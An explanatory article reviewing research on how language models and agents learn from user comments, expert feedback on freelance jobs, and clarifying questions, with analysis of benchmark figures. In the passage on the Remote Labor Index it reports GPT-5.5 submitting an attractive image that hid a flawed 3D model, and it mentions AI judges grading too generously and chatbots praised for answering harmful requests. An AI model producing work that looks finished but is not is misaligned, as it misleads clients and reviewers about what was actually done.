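A user asks an assistant to write an email inviting a colleague to a planning meeting. The draft begins "I am writing to enquire whether you might be available", and the user replies that it is too stiff. Most assistants can fix the draft, but the next email will be just as stiff unless something stores the comment or changes the model. Comments like this one come up in ordinary use, whereas Apple's designers gave their feedback in sessions arranged for the purpose.

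Researchers have tried three ways to make a user's comment on a draft email carry over to later drafts. They can train the model on the corrected email, keep a written note of the user's taste, or calculate how the comment would have changed the probability of each word in the draft and train the model on the difference. Both kinds of training change the model and may affect everyone who uses it, while a note affects only the user it describes.

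### Training on the revised email

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) trained a model to write short summaries of Reddit posts, but their procedure would work the same way for the email. The model writes the stiff draft, and a person describes its most important fault. The model then receives the request, the draft and the comment, and writes five revisions. It also estimates how likely each revision is to have dealt with the comment, and the researchers keep the one with the highest estimate. Finally, they fine-tune a model to produce that revision from the request alone, so it should learn to write the relaxed version without the comment.

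Paid annotators wrote the comments, and human evaluators compared the revisions with the first drafts.

| Revision | Preferred to the first draft | Dealt with the comment's main point |
|---|---|---|
| Made without the comment | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Made with the comment | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Made with the comment, best of five | 69.1% | 57.4% |

The comment clearly affected whether the revision fixed the fault. It changed overall preference by only 4.5 points, which could be chance, since each figure has a standard error of about two points. The researchers didn't select the best of five unguided revisions, so some of the last row's advantage may come from having more drafts to choose from.

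Summaries from the model trained on 5,000 revisions beat human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a model trained on human-written summaries and 27.3% for one trained on the unrevised drafts. No model was trained on unguided revisions, so these figures don't isolate what the comments contributed to training. Using a reward model fitted to ordinary comparisons to pick the best of 64 summaries worked better than any of these. When the reward model chose among summaries from the model trained on revisions, the win rate rose to 50.8%, about level with the human writers. The comments and the reward model therefore seem to have improved the summaries in different ways.

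Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, applied a similar method to users' comments in WildChat, a collection of over a million ordinary conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o classified about 27% of the users' messages as requests for another attempt that included some feedback. A small Llama model rewrote the replies in light of these messages, and the researchers trained it to prefer each rewrite to the original. During training, they also gave the model a "persona", a short summary of the user's preferences drawn from earlier conversations.

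OpenAI's o3 model then compared new replies with ChatGPT's in place of the users. The untrained Llama won 32.5% of these comparisons. Training it on replies regenerated without the comment or the original reply raised this to 46.3%, while training it instead on rewrites guided by the comment raised it to 52.0%. About 14 points of the 19.5-percentage-point gain were therefore achieved without using the comment.

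The comments also did not always fit the replies they were paired with. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers had replaced its replies with new ones from Llama. A user's complaint that an email was stiff could therefore be paired with a different email, which the user never saw and which might not have been stiff.

In this case, learning from corrections worked well only when a fixed reward model filtered the data. It removed rewrites that scored below the original, and a further filter removed other low-quality examples. Without filtering, the gain over the untrained model shrank from about 23 points to 2.5.

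Ten people also made 50 comparisons each between replies from the trained and untrained models, and they preferred the trained model's replies 72.6% of the time. However, they were judging other people's conversations, and this figure doesn't separate the effect of the comments from that of the rest of the training.

### Keeping a note of the user's taste

Suppose the user doesn't comment on the email but changes the opening to "Are you free on Tuesday?" and deletes the formal closing. The system in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) would turn this edit into a written note.

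The system first measures how much the user changed. If the edit is large enough, a language model writes a note describing the preference that would best explain it, such as "informal, short, no closing". The system stores this note with a numerical representation of the task. When the user next asks for an email, the system finds the most similar earlier tasks, merges their notes into one, and adds it to the prompt. The model's parameters stay the same, and the user can read and correct the note.

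Looking up similar tasks matters because the same person may want a relaxed email to a friend and a formal one to a manager. Gao and colleagues' test reflected this with four kinds of email and five kinds of document to summarise, each with its own hidden preference. For example, emails about a personal problem had to be informal with no closing, while reports to superiors needed a professional greeting. The system had to work out from the text and the edits which preference applied. GPT-4 simulated the user and edited any draft that did not match the preference.

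The table shows how much editing was needed across 200 tasks, measured in tokens (the words and parts of words that language models process). For methods with several versions, it shows the best result for each task.

| Method | Emails | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 31,103 | 48,269 |
| One general preference for all tasks | 24,562 | 57,915 |
| Similar past edits shown in the prompt | 30,949 | 38,560 |
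| Notes from similar tasks | 8,391 | 32,974 |
| True preference supplied | 1,851 | 6,573 |

The notes reduced editing by 73% for emails and by nearly a third for summaries. A single general preference increased editing of summaries by 20%, so applying a correction too widely can be worse than not using one.

Even so, the notes were often inaccurate. In the version that did best on emails, the note was closest to the correct preference only 36% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Perhaps the notes saved so much editing because several of the hidden preferences shared features, such as brevity.

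The simulated user was also more consistent than a real one, because it had a fixed preference for each kind of document and left alone any draft that met it. In a small check, three people edited summaries to fit a preference the researchers had assigned. They left 60% of the system's summaries unchanged, compared with 76.7% of those written using the assigned preference itself. This check didn't test whether a note can capture someone's own taste.

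Jin and colleagues' personas provide more recent evidence about such notes. Adding a persona to the untrained Llama's prompt raised its personalisation score only from 38.2% to 39.8% and slightly lowered its overall score. For the model trained on comment-guided rewrites, a persona raised the personalisation score from 54.6% to 62.5% and the overall score from 52.0% to 54.9%. Its instruction-following score fell by a point, possibly because the user's usual taste sometimes conflicted with the current request. A note about stiff emails may therefore help little until the model has learned to apply such notes.

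### Comparing probabilities with and without the comment

The remaining method trains on the original draft and needs no revision. A language model chooses each token according to probabilities that depend on the text so far. The researchers add "too stiff" to the prompt and have the model go through its own draft again, calculating how likely it would now have been to choose each token. The training signal for token i is

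A_i = log [P(token i | request, comment, earlier tokens) / P(token i | request, earlier tokens)]

For example, the model might give "enquire" a probability of 40% without the comment and 4% with it. The signal is then ln(0.04 / 0.40) ≈ −2.3, and training makes "enquire" less likely in that position. If "Tuesday" has a probability of 90% either way, the signal is zero and training leaves its probability unchanged. Researchers call this self-distillation because the model with the comment serves as the teacher for the same model without it.

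*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a request to make a friendly work email more formal. The method gave strongly negative signals to the words "Hey", "Quick" and "Just". When the user instead asked an unrelated question, 27 times 4, the signals were close to zero throughout the email.

They trained several small models on about 14,000 WildChat conversations that earlier researchers had selected for signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges answers to general instructions, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its creative writing score rose from 13.7 to 16.2. With the same number of randomly sampled conversations, the gains shrank to 1.4 and 0.3 points, and the score on difficult maths and coding prompts fell by 0.6. The users had been replying to older OpenAI models,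 so here too the comments were about text that the trained model had not written.

The effect was much larger when the model adapted to one user. In a test on summaries, the simulated user wanted concise, casual and beginner-friendly text. After 50 interactions, the adapted model beat its original version more than 85% of the time, and after 200, more than 95%. It did at least as well as a model that had a full description of the user in its prompt. In another run, the user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, and the model soon adapted. But Qwen3-8B both simulated the user and judged the results, so the test shows that the model learned to write what Qwen3-8B rates as casual, which a real user might not find casual enough.

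Adapting the model in this way also requires separate parameters for each user; otherwise one user's taste will affect everyone's emails. Gao and colleagues preferred notes partly because fine-tuning a model for millions of users would be expensive and could invalidate the safety testing done before release. Kleine Buening and colleagues themselves warn that a user could gradually steer a model towards unsafe behaviour.

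The method has outperformed training on a fixed reward on tasks with a correct answer. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems. The feedback came from automatic tests, such as a message that line 73 had divided by zero, and from the model's own successful attempts. The model solved 48.8% of the problems, compared with 41.2% after training with GRPO, which gives every token in an answer the same credit based on the answer's score. The model still did better than with GRPO when the researchers averaged the token signals into one number per answer, so the content of the feedback helped even without credit for individual tokens.

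This works only if the model can interpret the feedback. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse with self-distillation than with GRPO. Scheurer and colleagues found a similar limit in 2023, when only the largest of four GPT-3 models could delete specified offensive words from a sentence with any regularity, and it succeeded in only 38.5% of cases.

The form of the feedback also matters. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) had a separate language model criticise the trained model's reasoning step by step. Training on these critiques beat GRPO with a pass/fail reward by 16 points and self-distillation from a reference solution by 5. A comment such as "too stiff" is much vaguer than these critiques, so gains this large may not carry over to the email.

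Judging each token separately can also miss the later effects of an early choice. For example, an email might open with an apology that seems harmless but leads to a long, stiff explanation. The signal would penalise the stiff phrases more than the apology that led to them. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) identifies this weakness and shows that existing self-distillation methods don't guarantee steady improvement.

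### Where comments made models worse

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested whether the content of users' complaints makes better training data. They took replies that users had complained about in WildChat and in LMSYS, a collection of conversations in which people were mostly trying out chatbots. GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than most of the original chatbots, answered each request again, either from scratch or with the first reply and the complaint included in its prompt. They then trained two smaller models to imitate these answers, and GPT-4 scored the trained models' answers to two sets of questions. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written for testing, and WildBench has longer and more complex requests from real users.

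| Source of complaints | Trained model | MT-Bench: from scratch | MT-Bench: with complaint | WildBench: from scratch | WildBench: with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | Vicuna-7B | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.65 | 24.47 |
| LMSYS | Mistral-7B | 5.87 | 5.86 | 48.97 | 41.47 |
| WildChat | Vicuna-7B | 6.38 | 6.86 | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| WildChat | Mistral-7B | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.66 | 31.80 |

Using the complaint helped in three of the four comparisons on MT-Bench and made no difference in the other. On WildBench, it lowered the score every time, in one case by 20 points.

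Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already make clear what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow those requests less closely. The email shows how this could happen. The original request didn't mention tone, and the user asked for a relaxed one only after seeing the draft. A model trained to produce the relaxed email from the original request learns to use a relaxed tone unprompted, which the next user may not want.

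A separate comparison of the regenerated LMSYS answers fits this explanation. A reward model given only the original request scored the answer written with the complaint above a fresh answer in 19% of cases. When the model was also given the complaint, the figure rose to 48%, which is still no advantage over the fresh answer.

Jin and colleagues may have had better results because they filtered the rewrites heavily and trained on the contrast between each rewrite and the original. In their tests, training on this contrast worked better than imitating the rewrites. It may also have helped that the same model wrote the original and the rewrite. Liu and colleagues used a stronger model for the rewrites, which could avoid many of the faults without reading the complaint.

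Some of the noise comes from errors in identifying the comments. GPT-4o-mini correctly sorted only 55% of user messages into praise, complaint or neither in conversations that Liu and colleagues had labelled by hand. Praise can also mislead, as thumbs-up ratings can, because some users praised a chatbot for answering harmful requests it should have refused.

### One user's taste and everyone's errors

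If the email had said Thursday when the user asked for Tuesday, anyone making the same request would want the mistake fixed, so a shared model should learn from the correction. Whether an email is too stiff is more often a matter of taste. Jin and colleagues summarised the apparent preferences of 5,000 WildChat users and found that 84.5% preferred a serious, formal tone and 4.9% a casual one. Training on everyone's comments together could therefore make emails more formal, the opposite of what this user wanted. However, these figures may partly reflect what people used ChatGPT for, since someone who wants a formal report may still like casual emails.

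The same comment, such as "too stiff", can also point to an error in one email and a matter of taste in another. Almost anyone would find "Dear Sir or Madam" too stiff for a note to a close friend. One way to tell the difference would be to check whether people who make similar requests also make the same complaint. Jin and colleagues found that training on comments from 1,268 users worked better than training on a similar amount of data from 10. This could mean that corrections that recur across users are more useful to a shared model, although the larger group also gave the model more tastes to learn.

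With self-distillation, the model learns the preferences of the people whose conversations it is trained on. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, the training signal increases the hidden reward of the user who wrote the comment. Training on one person's conversations therefore adapts the model to that person, while training on many people's conversations mixes their rewards, much as a pooled reward model does.

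Personas offer a way to train one shared model without erasing these differences. For mathematical errors, Jin and colleagues instead simulated users without personas, who pointed to the faulty step in a solution but didn't say how to fix it. They then trained the model on the resulting rewrites. Its average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, but they didn't compare it with a model trained on unguided rewrites.

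## Expert feedback on agents doing paid freelance jobs

An agent can also use a comment in its next attempt at the same job, without any training in between. Upwork, an online marketplace where clients hire freelancers, tested this in *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It gave three agents 322 jobs that clients had already posted and paid for. Expert freelancers graded the results and commented on the faults, and the agents then tried most of the failed jobs again.

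All three agents completed more jobs after the second attempt. But none of them retried a job without comments, so the study can't separate the effect of the comments from the effect of trying again.

### The jobs and their rubrics

Yi and colleagues chose fixed-price jobs with clear requirements, nearly all costing less than $500. Freelancers checked that each job post and its attachments contained everything needed for the work, which should have removed most ambiguous requests. Rabinovich (2025) reports in *Upwork’s New Human+Agent Productivity Index Reveals Up to 70% Boost* that such simple jobs make up less than 6% of the value of work sold on the platform. He is Upwork's chief technology officer and co-authored the paper with Yi.

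For each job, a freelancer from the relevant field wrote a rubric, a list of 5 to 20 criteria that the work could pass or fail. The freelancer labelled each criterion as critical, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. An agent completed a job only if its work met every critical and important criterion. (The web page where Upwork presents the results gives a stricter definition, under which every criterion has to pass.)

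The same page has five sample jobs. In one, a client wants a web page about airport parking translated into Italian and expects native fluency, but no criterion covers how well the Italian reads. The critical criteria are that the page is in Italian, keeps the original hyperlinks and ends with the frequently asked questions. The important ones include a PDF file and a length of 1,675 words.

The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 inside the same simple program. They could read attachments and save files but couldn't search the web. After each attempt, a freelancer marked the criteria as passed or failed and explained why. For a retry, the agent received its earlier work and these comments.

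In Yi and colleagues' procedure, the agent also had the rubric from the start. A comment on the Italian page could point out that two links were missing, but the agent already had the instruction to keep them. The comments were mostly about where agents had fallen short of known requirements, with less need to supply missing facts.

### From 14 points to "up to 70%"

The table shows how many of the 322 jobs each agent completed before and after one round of comments. The last column covers only the failed jobs that the agent retried.

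| Agent | First attempt | After one round | Gain | Relative gain | Retried failures rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 11.5 points | 29% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 12.4 points | 63% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 14.0 points | 71% | 19.0% |

In a press release, Upwork (2025) said that collaboration between people and agents had increased completion rates "by up to 70%". This figure comes from GPT-5, whose completion rate rose 14.0 percentage points from 19.6%, a relative gain of 71%. Claude gained almost as many points but started about twice as high, so its relative gain was 29%. Even with the comments, GPT-5 failed two-thirds of the jobs and completed fewer than Claude had completed alone.

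Upwork has a financial interest in the larger number because it earns money when clients hire freelancers and, VentureBeat reports, is building a system called Uma to divide work between freelancers and AI agents. The press release and Rabinovich's post both present the results as support for the company's view that people and agents work best together. Neither mentions the missing control, which Yi and colleagues list among the paper's limitations.

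Rabinovich also told VentureBeat that agents get better the more feedback they receive. But only Claude had a third attempt. Yi and colleagues fitted a curve to its three completion rates and estimated that the rate would level off at 57% with further attempts. They warn this estimate is unreliable because they fitted three unknowns to three data points.

### Gains by type of work

Completion rates by field don't support VentureBeat's claim that agents improved most with human feedback in writing, translation and marketing. The claim would be important if true, because taste matters most in these fields.

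| Field | Jobs | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and architecture | 91 | 56% → 60% | 33% → 56% | 30% → 51% |
| Sales and marketing | 59 | 32% → 47% | 17% → 31% | 7% → 24% |
| Accounting and consulting | 51 | 31% → 42% | 15% → 24% | 21% → 31% |
| Writing | 43 | 51% → 61% | 4% → 16% | 14% → 31% |
| Admin support | about 33 | 21% → 27% | 6% → 15% | 6% → 18% |
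| Web, mobile and software | about 19 | 68% → 84% | 58% → 74% | 53% → 63% |
| Data science | 14 | 64% → 93% | 57% → 57% | 50% → 57% |
| Translation | 12 | 17% → 33% | 25% → 42% | 8% → 17% |

(The percentages imply the two approximate job counts. Weighted by these counts, the first-attempt rates come out two to three points above the overall rates, so the figures for each field are not exact.)

The largest gain from expert feedback in writing, translation or marketing was 17 points, compared with 23 in engineering and 29 in data science, where Claude gained the most. But some of these fields contain very few jobs. In data science, Claude's gain represents four jobs and GPT-5's gain of seven points represents one, while Gemini gained nothing. The 17-point gain in translation represents two jobs.

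Pooling the fields gives a steadier comparison. Across the 114 jobs in writing, translation and marketing, the gains were about 13 points for Claude, 14 for Gemini and 16 for GPT-5. Across the roughly 124 jobs in engineering, data science and software, they were 9 points for Claude, 19 for Gemini and 18 for GPT-5.

The technical fields also had fewer failures left to fix. Claude's gain was about 21% of its first-attempt failures in both groups. Gemini's was 32% in the technical group and 16% in the other, and GPT-5's was 28% and 18%. Subjective fields can look more responsive to feedback because some starting rates were low. Gemini's success rate in writing quadrupled, but only from 4% to 16%.

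The rubrics also left out most of what makes these fields subjective. Upwork told the freelancers who wrote them to avoid terms such as "high-quality" and to choose criteria that anyone could verify within a minute or two. It told graders to judge whether the work complied with the contract and to ignore quality beyond the stated criteria. A few criteria still required subjective judgement, such as whether a set of app screens had a consistent visual style. Rabinovich acknowledges that the index doesn't measure tone or style.

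Yi and colleagues grouped the failed criteria by topic. The largest group, at 15%, concerned the format and content of the deliverable. Requirements for spreadsheet rows and columns made up 9%, and language quality and formatting only 6%. A higher completion rate in translation could therefore mean that more pages kept their links without the Italian being any better. The clients who had posted the jobs took no part, so no agent received corrections from the person whose taste mattered.

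### What an unguided retry might have achieved

The agents retried only the jobs they had failed and kept their passes on the rest, so the completion rate could rise but not fall, whatever happened between attempts.

Without unguided retries for comparison, the published rates don't show whether the guidance helped. Guided retries succeeded on 23.3% of the failed jobs that Claude retried, 18.0% of Gemini's and 19.0% of GPT-5's. None of these rates is higher than the agent's success rate on its first attempt (39.8%, 19.9% and 19.6%). If the failed jobs were no harder than the rest, and a second attempt had the same chance of success as the first, unguided retries would have done at least as well.

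The failed jobs were probably harder. Two of Upwork's five sample jobs require information from the web, which the agents couldn't search, and expert feedback couldn't give them access. One of these jobs is to find marketing contacts at American app companies. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* notes that the agent failed this job both alone and with an expert's guidance.

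Suppose that GPT-5 had no chance on half of the jobs and a 39.2% chance on each of the others. Out of 100 jobs, it would complete 19.6 and fail 80.4, including 30.4 that it could do. Retrying without comments would rescue 39.2% of those 30.4 jobs, or about 11.9, which is 14.8% of the 80.4 failures. The comments would then account for only about 4 percentage points of the 19.0% rescue rate.

If GPT-5 could not do three-quarters of the jobs, it would need a 78.4% chance of success on the rest to reach the same first-attempt rate. An unguided retry would then fix 5.3% of failures, and the comments would account for almost 14 percentage points. The published results fit both cases, so the effect of the comments is unknown.

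The choice of jobs for the second attempt could also have affected the rescue rates. The published figures imply that Claude retried about 82% of its failures, Gemini 86% and GPT-5 92%. If the omitted jobs were the hardest to rescue, the rates are higher than they would have been if every failure had been retried.

Coding experiments give some idea of how often plain retries work. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026), an agent made 450 attempts to fix bugs in Python projects and failed 181 times. Plain retries fixed 29.8% of those failures, about half the success rate of the first attempts. Giving the agent the history of its failed attempt raised the retry success rate by an estimated 9.4 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

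If plain retries of the freelance jobs were also half as successful as first attempts, they would have succeeded on about 20% of the jobs Claude failed and 10% of those Gemini and GPT-5 failed. The experts' comments would then account for about 3 percentage points of Claude's improvement, 8 of Gemini's and 9 of GPT-5's. This is only an illustration, because the ratio of retry success to first-attempt success depends on the agent and on how much the jobs differ in difficulty.

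More information about a failure doesn't always help. *VRL-Bench* (2026) tested three methods that let an agent learn from written records of its failures, and compared them with plain retries, which had no memory. The agents had six tries at each task on simple web pages or a simulated shop. None of the methods beat plain retries in all six combinations of model and environment. The closest did so in five, but in the sixth it lowered the success rate from 50% to 45%. However, these records came from the agents' own attempts, and an expert's comments might be more useful.

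*Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) uses more informative controls in testing agents that write programs to operate robots. Some retries repeat the prompt without feedback. Others include feedback from a different failure at the same task, to test whether feedback has to address the specific failure. For the Italian page, this would mean giving one agent the comments written about another agent's translation. If these helped as much as comments on its own translation, the comments would mainly be general advice, which Upwork could write once and reuse.

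### The reviewers

Yi and colleagues didn't measure how often two graders would agree. Small grading errors could matter a great deal, because failing one critical or important criterion fails the whole job. Suppose a rubric has eight such criteria, and a grader wrongly fails 3% of the criteria that the work meets. About 22% of fully compliant deliverables would then fail. Most of these would pass a second grading even if the agent had changed nothing, and the researchers would count them as rescued.

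According to Upwork, the freelancers who gave the feedback also scored the results, so they may have favoured revisions that followed their own suggestions. Blind grading by someone else would have reduced this risk.

The reviewers were also unusually experienced. Each had a 100% job success score, and together they had earned more than $1 million on the platform. As People Managing People points out, the study included no junior reviewers, so it can't show how much the benefit depends on expertise.

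### When a review is worth its cost

VentureBeat reports that each round of review took about 20 minutes on average. According to People Managing People, guided runs took 14.5 minutes, compared with 3.6 for the agent alone. The 14.5 minutes presumably excludes the reviewer's time, since it is shorter than the average review.

To decide whether a review is worthwhile, Yi and colleagues calculate the expected net value of each way of doing a job as sV − c. Here s is the chance of success, V is what a successful job is worth to the client, and c is the cost. A more reliable but more expensive method H breaks even with a cheaper method L when

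V* = (c_H − c_L) / (s_H − s_L)

Suppose a reviewer earns $30 an hour, so a 20-minute review costs $10, and ignore the small cost of running the agent. With GPT-5's gain of 14.0 points, a review is worth paying for if the job is worth more than 10 / 0.14, or about $71. For Claude, which gained 11.5 points, the threshold is about $87. If the client also wants someone to check the revised work, the cost doubles and GPT-5's threshold rises to about $143. Budgets for 90% of the jobs were between $10 and $200, so a review would make sense for some jobs and not others.

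The client could also hire a freelancer to do the whole job. If the freelancer charges $100 and always succeeds, hiring them is the best choice for jobs worth more than (100 − 10) / (1 − 0.335), or about $135. GPT-5 with a single $10 review would then be the best choice for jobs worth between $71 and $135. If the freelancer charges $60, this range shrinks to between $71 and $75.

These thresholds assume that the comments caused the whole gain. But removing the comments might not save much time, because someone would still have to check which jobs had failed. At one to two minutes per criterion, checking ten criteria would take 10 to 20 minutes, which could be most of the review time. If writing the comments adds only a few minutes, even a small benefit could justify them.

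The formula also treats a failed job as worth nothing but otherwise harmless. A client who used GPT-5 without review would receive unacceptable work about four times in five and would have no indication of which jobs had succeeded. Yi and colleagues call their economic analysis illustrative, and it leaves out several practical problems like this one.

### Newer agents on freelance work

Upwork promised to refresh the benchmark with new jobs, but in August 2026 the benchmark's page still described the original 322 jobs. Upwork does not seem to have published a later edition with newer models or retries without expert feedback. An earlier Upwork paper, *Towards Real-World Evaluation of Agentic Work in Freelance Marketplaces* (Terzolo, Yi and colleagues), also let agents revise their work after human feedback, but reported initial results only for writing jobs.

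The Remote Labor Index tests newer agents on harder freelance projects, without feedback. Its 240 projects, together worth $144,000, include architectural drawings, animation and web apps. People compare each result with a paid professional's work and decide whether a client would accept it. This standard measures quality more directly than Upwork's rubrics do.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index first appeared. Within eight months, the best agent's rate had risen to 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. This newer agent ran on Anthropic's Fable 5 and attempted only 218 of the projects. If it had failed all the others, its rate would still have been 14.6%.

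Newer agents might therefore complete many of Upwork's simple jobs on their first attempt. That would leave fewer failures for experts' comments to fix, and the remaining failures might be harder to fix.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with AI. The AI judges ranked the agents in the right order but were far too generous, giving GPT-5.5 almost three times the rate people gave it. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a building, but its 3D model was flawed. A reviewer had to open the model to notice, and the work would have passed a rubric that only required a picture.

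## Agents that ask about what the instructions leave out

The experts on Upwork commented after an agent had failed. An agent can also ask questions before it fails, if it notices that it lacks information that only the requester has. Researchers who study this treat ambiguity as missing information. They remove a detail from a task that agents can already do, let the agent question a simulated user, and measure how much of the lost performance the agent recovers.

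### Removing details from a solved task

One of the tasks that Pu and colleagues altered for LHAW comes from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated software company. The agent has to open a spreadsheet, make a formatted copy of one sheet, colour the header cells sky blue (#87CEEB) and centre every value horizontally.

A language model first lists the details in the instructions. It rates how badly a wrong value for each detail would damage the result and how easily an agent could guess the right one. It then removes one or two details in one of three ways. If the instructions say to change the header background to a certain colour, for example, the model can delete just the colour, make it vague ("a specific shade of blue") or make it generic ("an appropriate color").

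Agents then attempt each altered task several times. The researchers class the missing detail as critical if the agents always fail. They class the task as divergent if the results vary, and as benign if the agents reliably succeed anyway. They discard alterations that turn the task into a different valid one.

Making a detail vague hurt performance more than deleting it. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 29.6% of TheAgentCompany tasks with a deleted detail and 19.2% of those with a vague one. Pu and colleagues suggest that an agent may notice a missing detail but guess confidently at the meaning of a vague phrase such as "the file".

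The final benchmark mostly tests how agents handle details that the researchers deleted from the instructions. The agent can question a simulated user, a language model that has the original instructions. If the agent asks about the header colour, for example, the simulated user can reply #87CEEB. It tells the agent to use its best judgement on anything the researchers did not remove. The table shows the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts, averaged over the models tested.

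| Tasks | Full instructions | Details removed | Details removed, agent could ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using connected tools (MCP-Atlas) | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| Office work (TheAgentCompany) | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| Code repair (SWE-Bench Pro) | 91% | 73% | 79% |

Asking questions restored over half of the loss on the tool tasks but only about a fifth on the office tasks. These fractions are rough. The researchers chose tool tasks that three of the models had already solved, so those models started from a perfect score that they might not repeat on new attempts.

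Selection may also have inflated some gains. On code repair, GPT-5.2 improved by 22 points when it could ask, far more than any other model, and its success rate on the variants with critical gaps rose from 0% to 71%. But the other three models solved 26% to 45% of those variants without asking. GPT-5.2 also scored 100% on the remaining variants, which suggests that the researchers had used its attempts to sort the variants into the two groups. If so, GPT-5.2 would probably have solved some of the "critical" ones on a second try even without an answer to its questions, which is the same problem as with the retried freelance jobs.

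### Scoring the questions as well as the result

An agent that asks about everything would find out the missing colour but waste the user's time. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) therefore also scores the agents' questions. Human annotators at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for AI training, put three to five gaps into each of 300 software and database tasks. A gap could be a missing value, an ambiguous phrase or a contradiction. For example, one request to count "quick pit stops" doesn't define "quick".

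Each gap has one correct resolution, which the agent should be unable to find or guess. The agent must resolve every gap to pass. A language model plays the human, returning the stored answer if a question targets one of the gaps and replying "irrelevant question" otherwise.

Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a gap, and recall is the share of gaps that its questions resolve. Ask-F1 combines them:

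Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has four gaps and the agent asks five questions, three of which resolve different gaps. Precision is 60%, recall is 75%, and Ask-F1, their harmonic mean, is about 67%. In Trinh and colleagues' own example, an agent asks 50 questions and resolves four of five gaps. Its recall is 80% but its precision is only 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. A simple average would be 44%, so using the harmonic mean makes it harder to score well by asking about everything.

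The table shows how often four models solved the tasks in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database, full information | Database, could ask | Ask-F1 | Software, full information | Software, could ask | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
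| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

The researchers kept only tasks that strong models could solve with full information and that had a success rate of 5% or less when agents could not ask questions. Because of this selection, the informative success rates are those for agents that could ask. Most of these are much closer to the rates without questions than to the rates with full information.

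The models went wrong in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex asked roughly one question per database task, although each task had about four gaps, and resolved 14% of the gaps. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per task and resolved 59%, but only 36% of its questions were on target. Claude resolved 61% of the gaps, and 54% of its questions were on target, but it solved only 39% of the tasks.

An agent fails a task if it misses even one gap in the instructions. If Claude had a 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps independently, it would resolve all four in about 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts on 36% of tasks. That is close to its actual rate, so even an agent that is fairly good at asking questions will often fail a task with several gaps.

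Newer models on the benchmark's leaderboard did only a little better. GPT-5.5 solved 29% of all the tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 27%, compared with 24% for Opus 4.6.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the models can do the work but lack the judgement to ask. Some of the shortfall may come from the simulated human, though, which rejects questions it classifies as too broad and resolves at most one gap per question. A real colleague who heard "Can you check these definitions with me?" might well explain three at once.

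### Goals, context and constraints

How much an answer can help also depends on what is missing from the instructions. For *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version had full instructions, and in the other six the goal, context or constraints were vague or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work, for a total of 20,160 runs.

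Nobody answered the agents' questions. When an agent asked one, the researchers replaced that run's result with the same agent's average result on the full instructions. Suppose an agent asks in 30 of 100 runs, finishes none of those 30, and finishes 80% of its runs with full instructions. The estimated gain is 30 × 0.8, or 24 percentage points.

| What was wrong with the instructions | Runs that asked | Completed | Completed within the rules | Estimated gain in completion |
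|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal vague | 13.2% | 25.9% | 25.0% | 6.6 points |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 13.8% | 12.5% | 24.2 points |
| Context vague | 11.7% | 30.4% | 27.8% | 6.4 points |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 21.0% | 19.4% | 9.6 points |
| Constraints vague | 5.8% | 72.3% | 33.7% | 1.1 points |
| Constraints missing | 4.9% | 77.5% | 0.0% | 1.3 points |

Averaged over the vague and missing versions, answers would raise completion by an estimated 15.4 points for goals, 8.0 for context and 1.2 for constraints. Agents completed 77.0% of the runs with full instructions, and even for goals the estimated gain recovers only about a quarter of the drop from that rate, mainly because agents seldom asked. As in LHAW, agents seem to have been less likely to notice the problem when the wording was vague. They asked less than half as often when the goal was vague as when it was missing.

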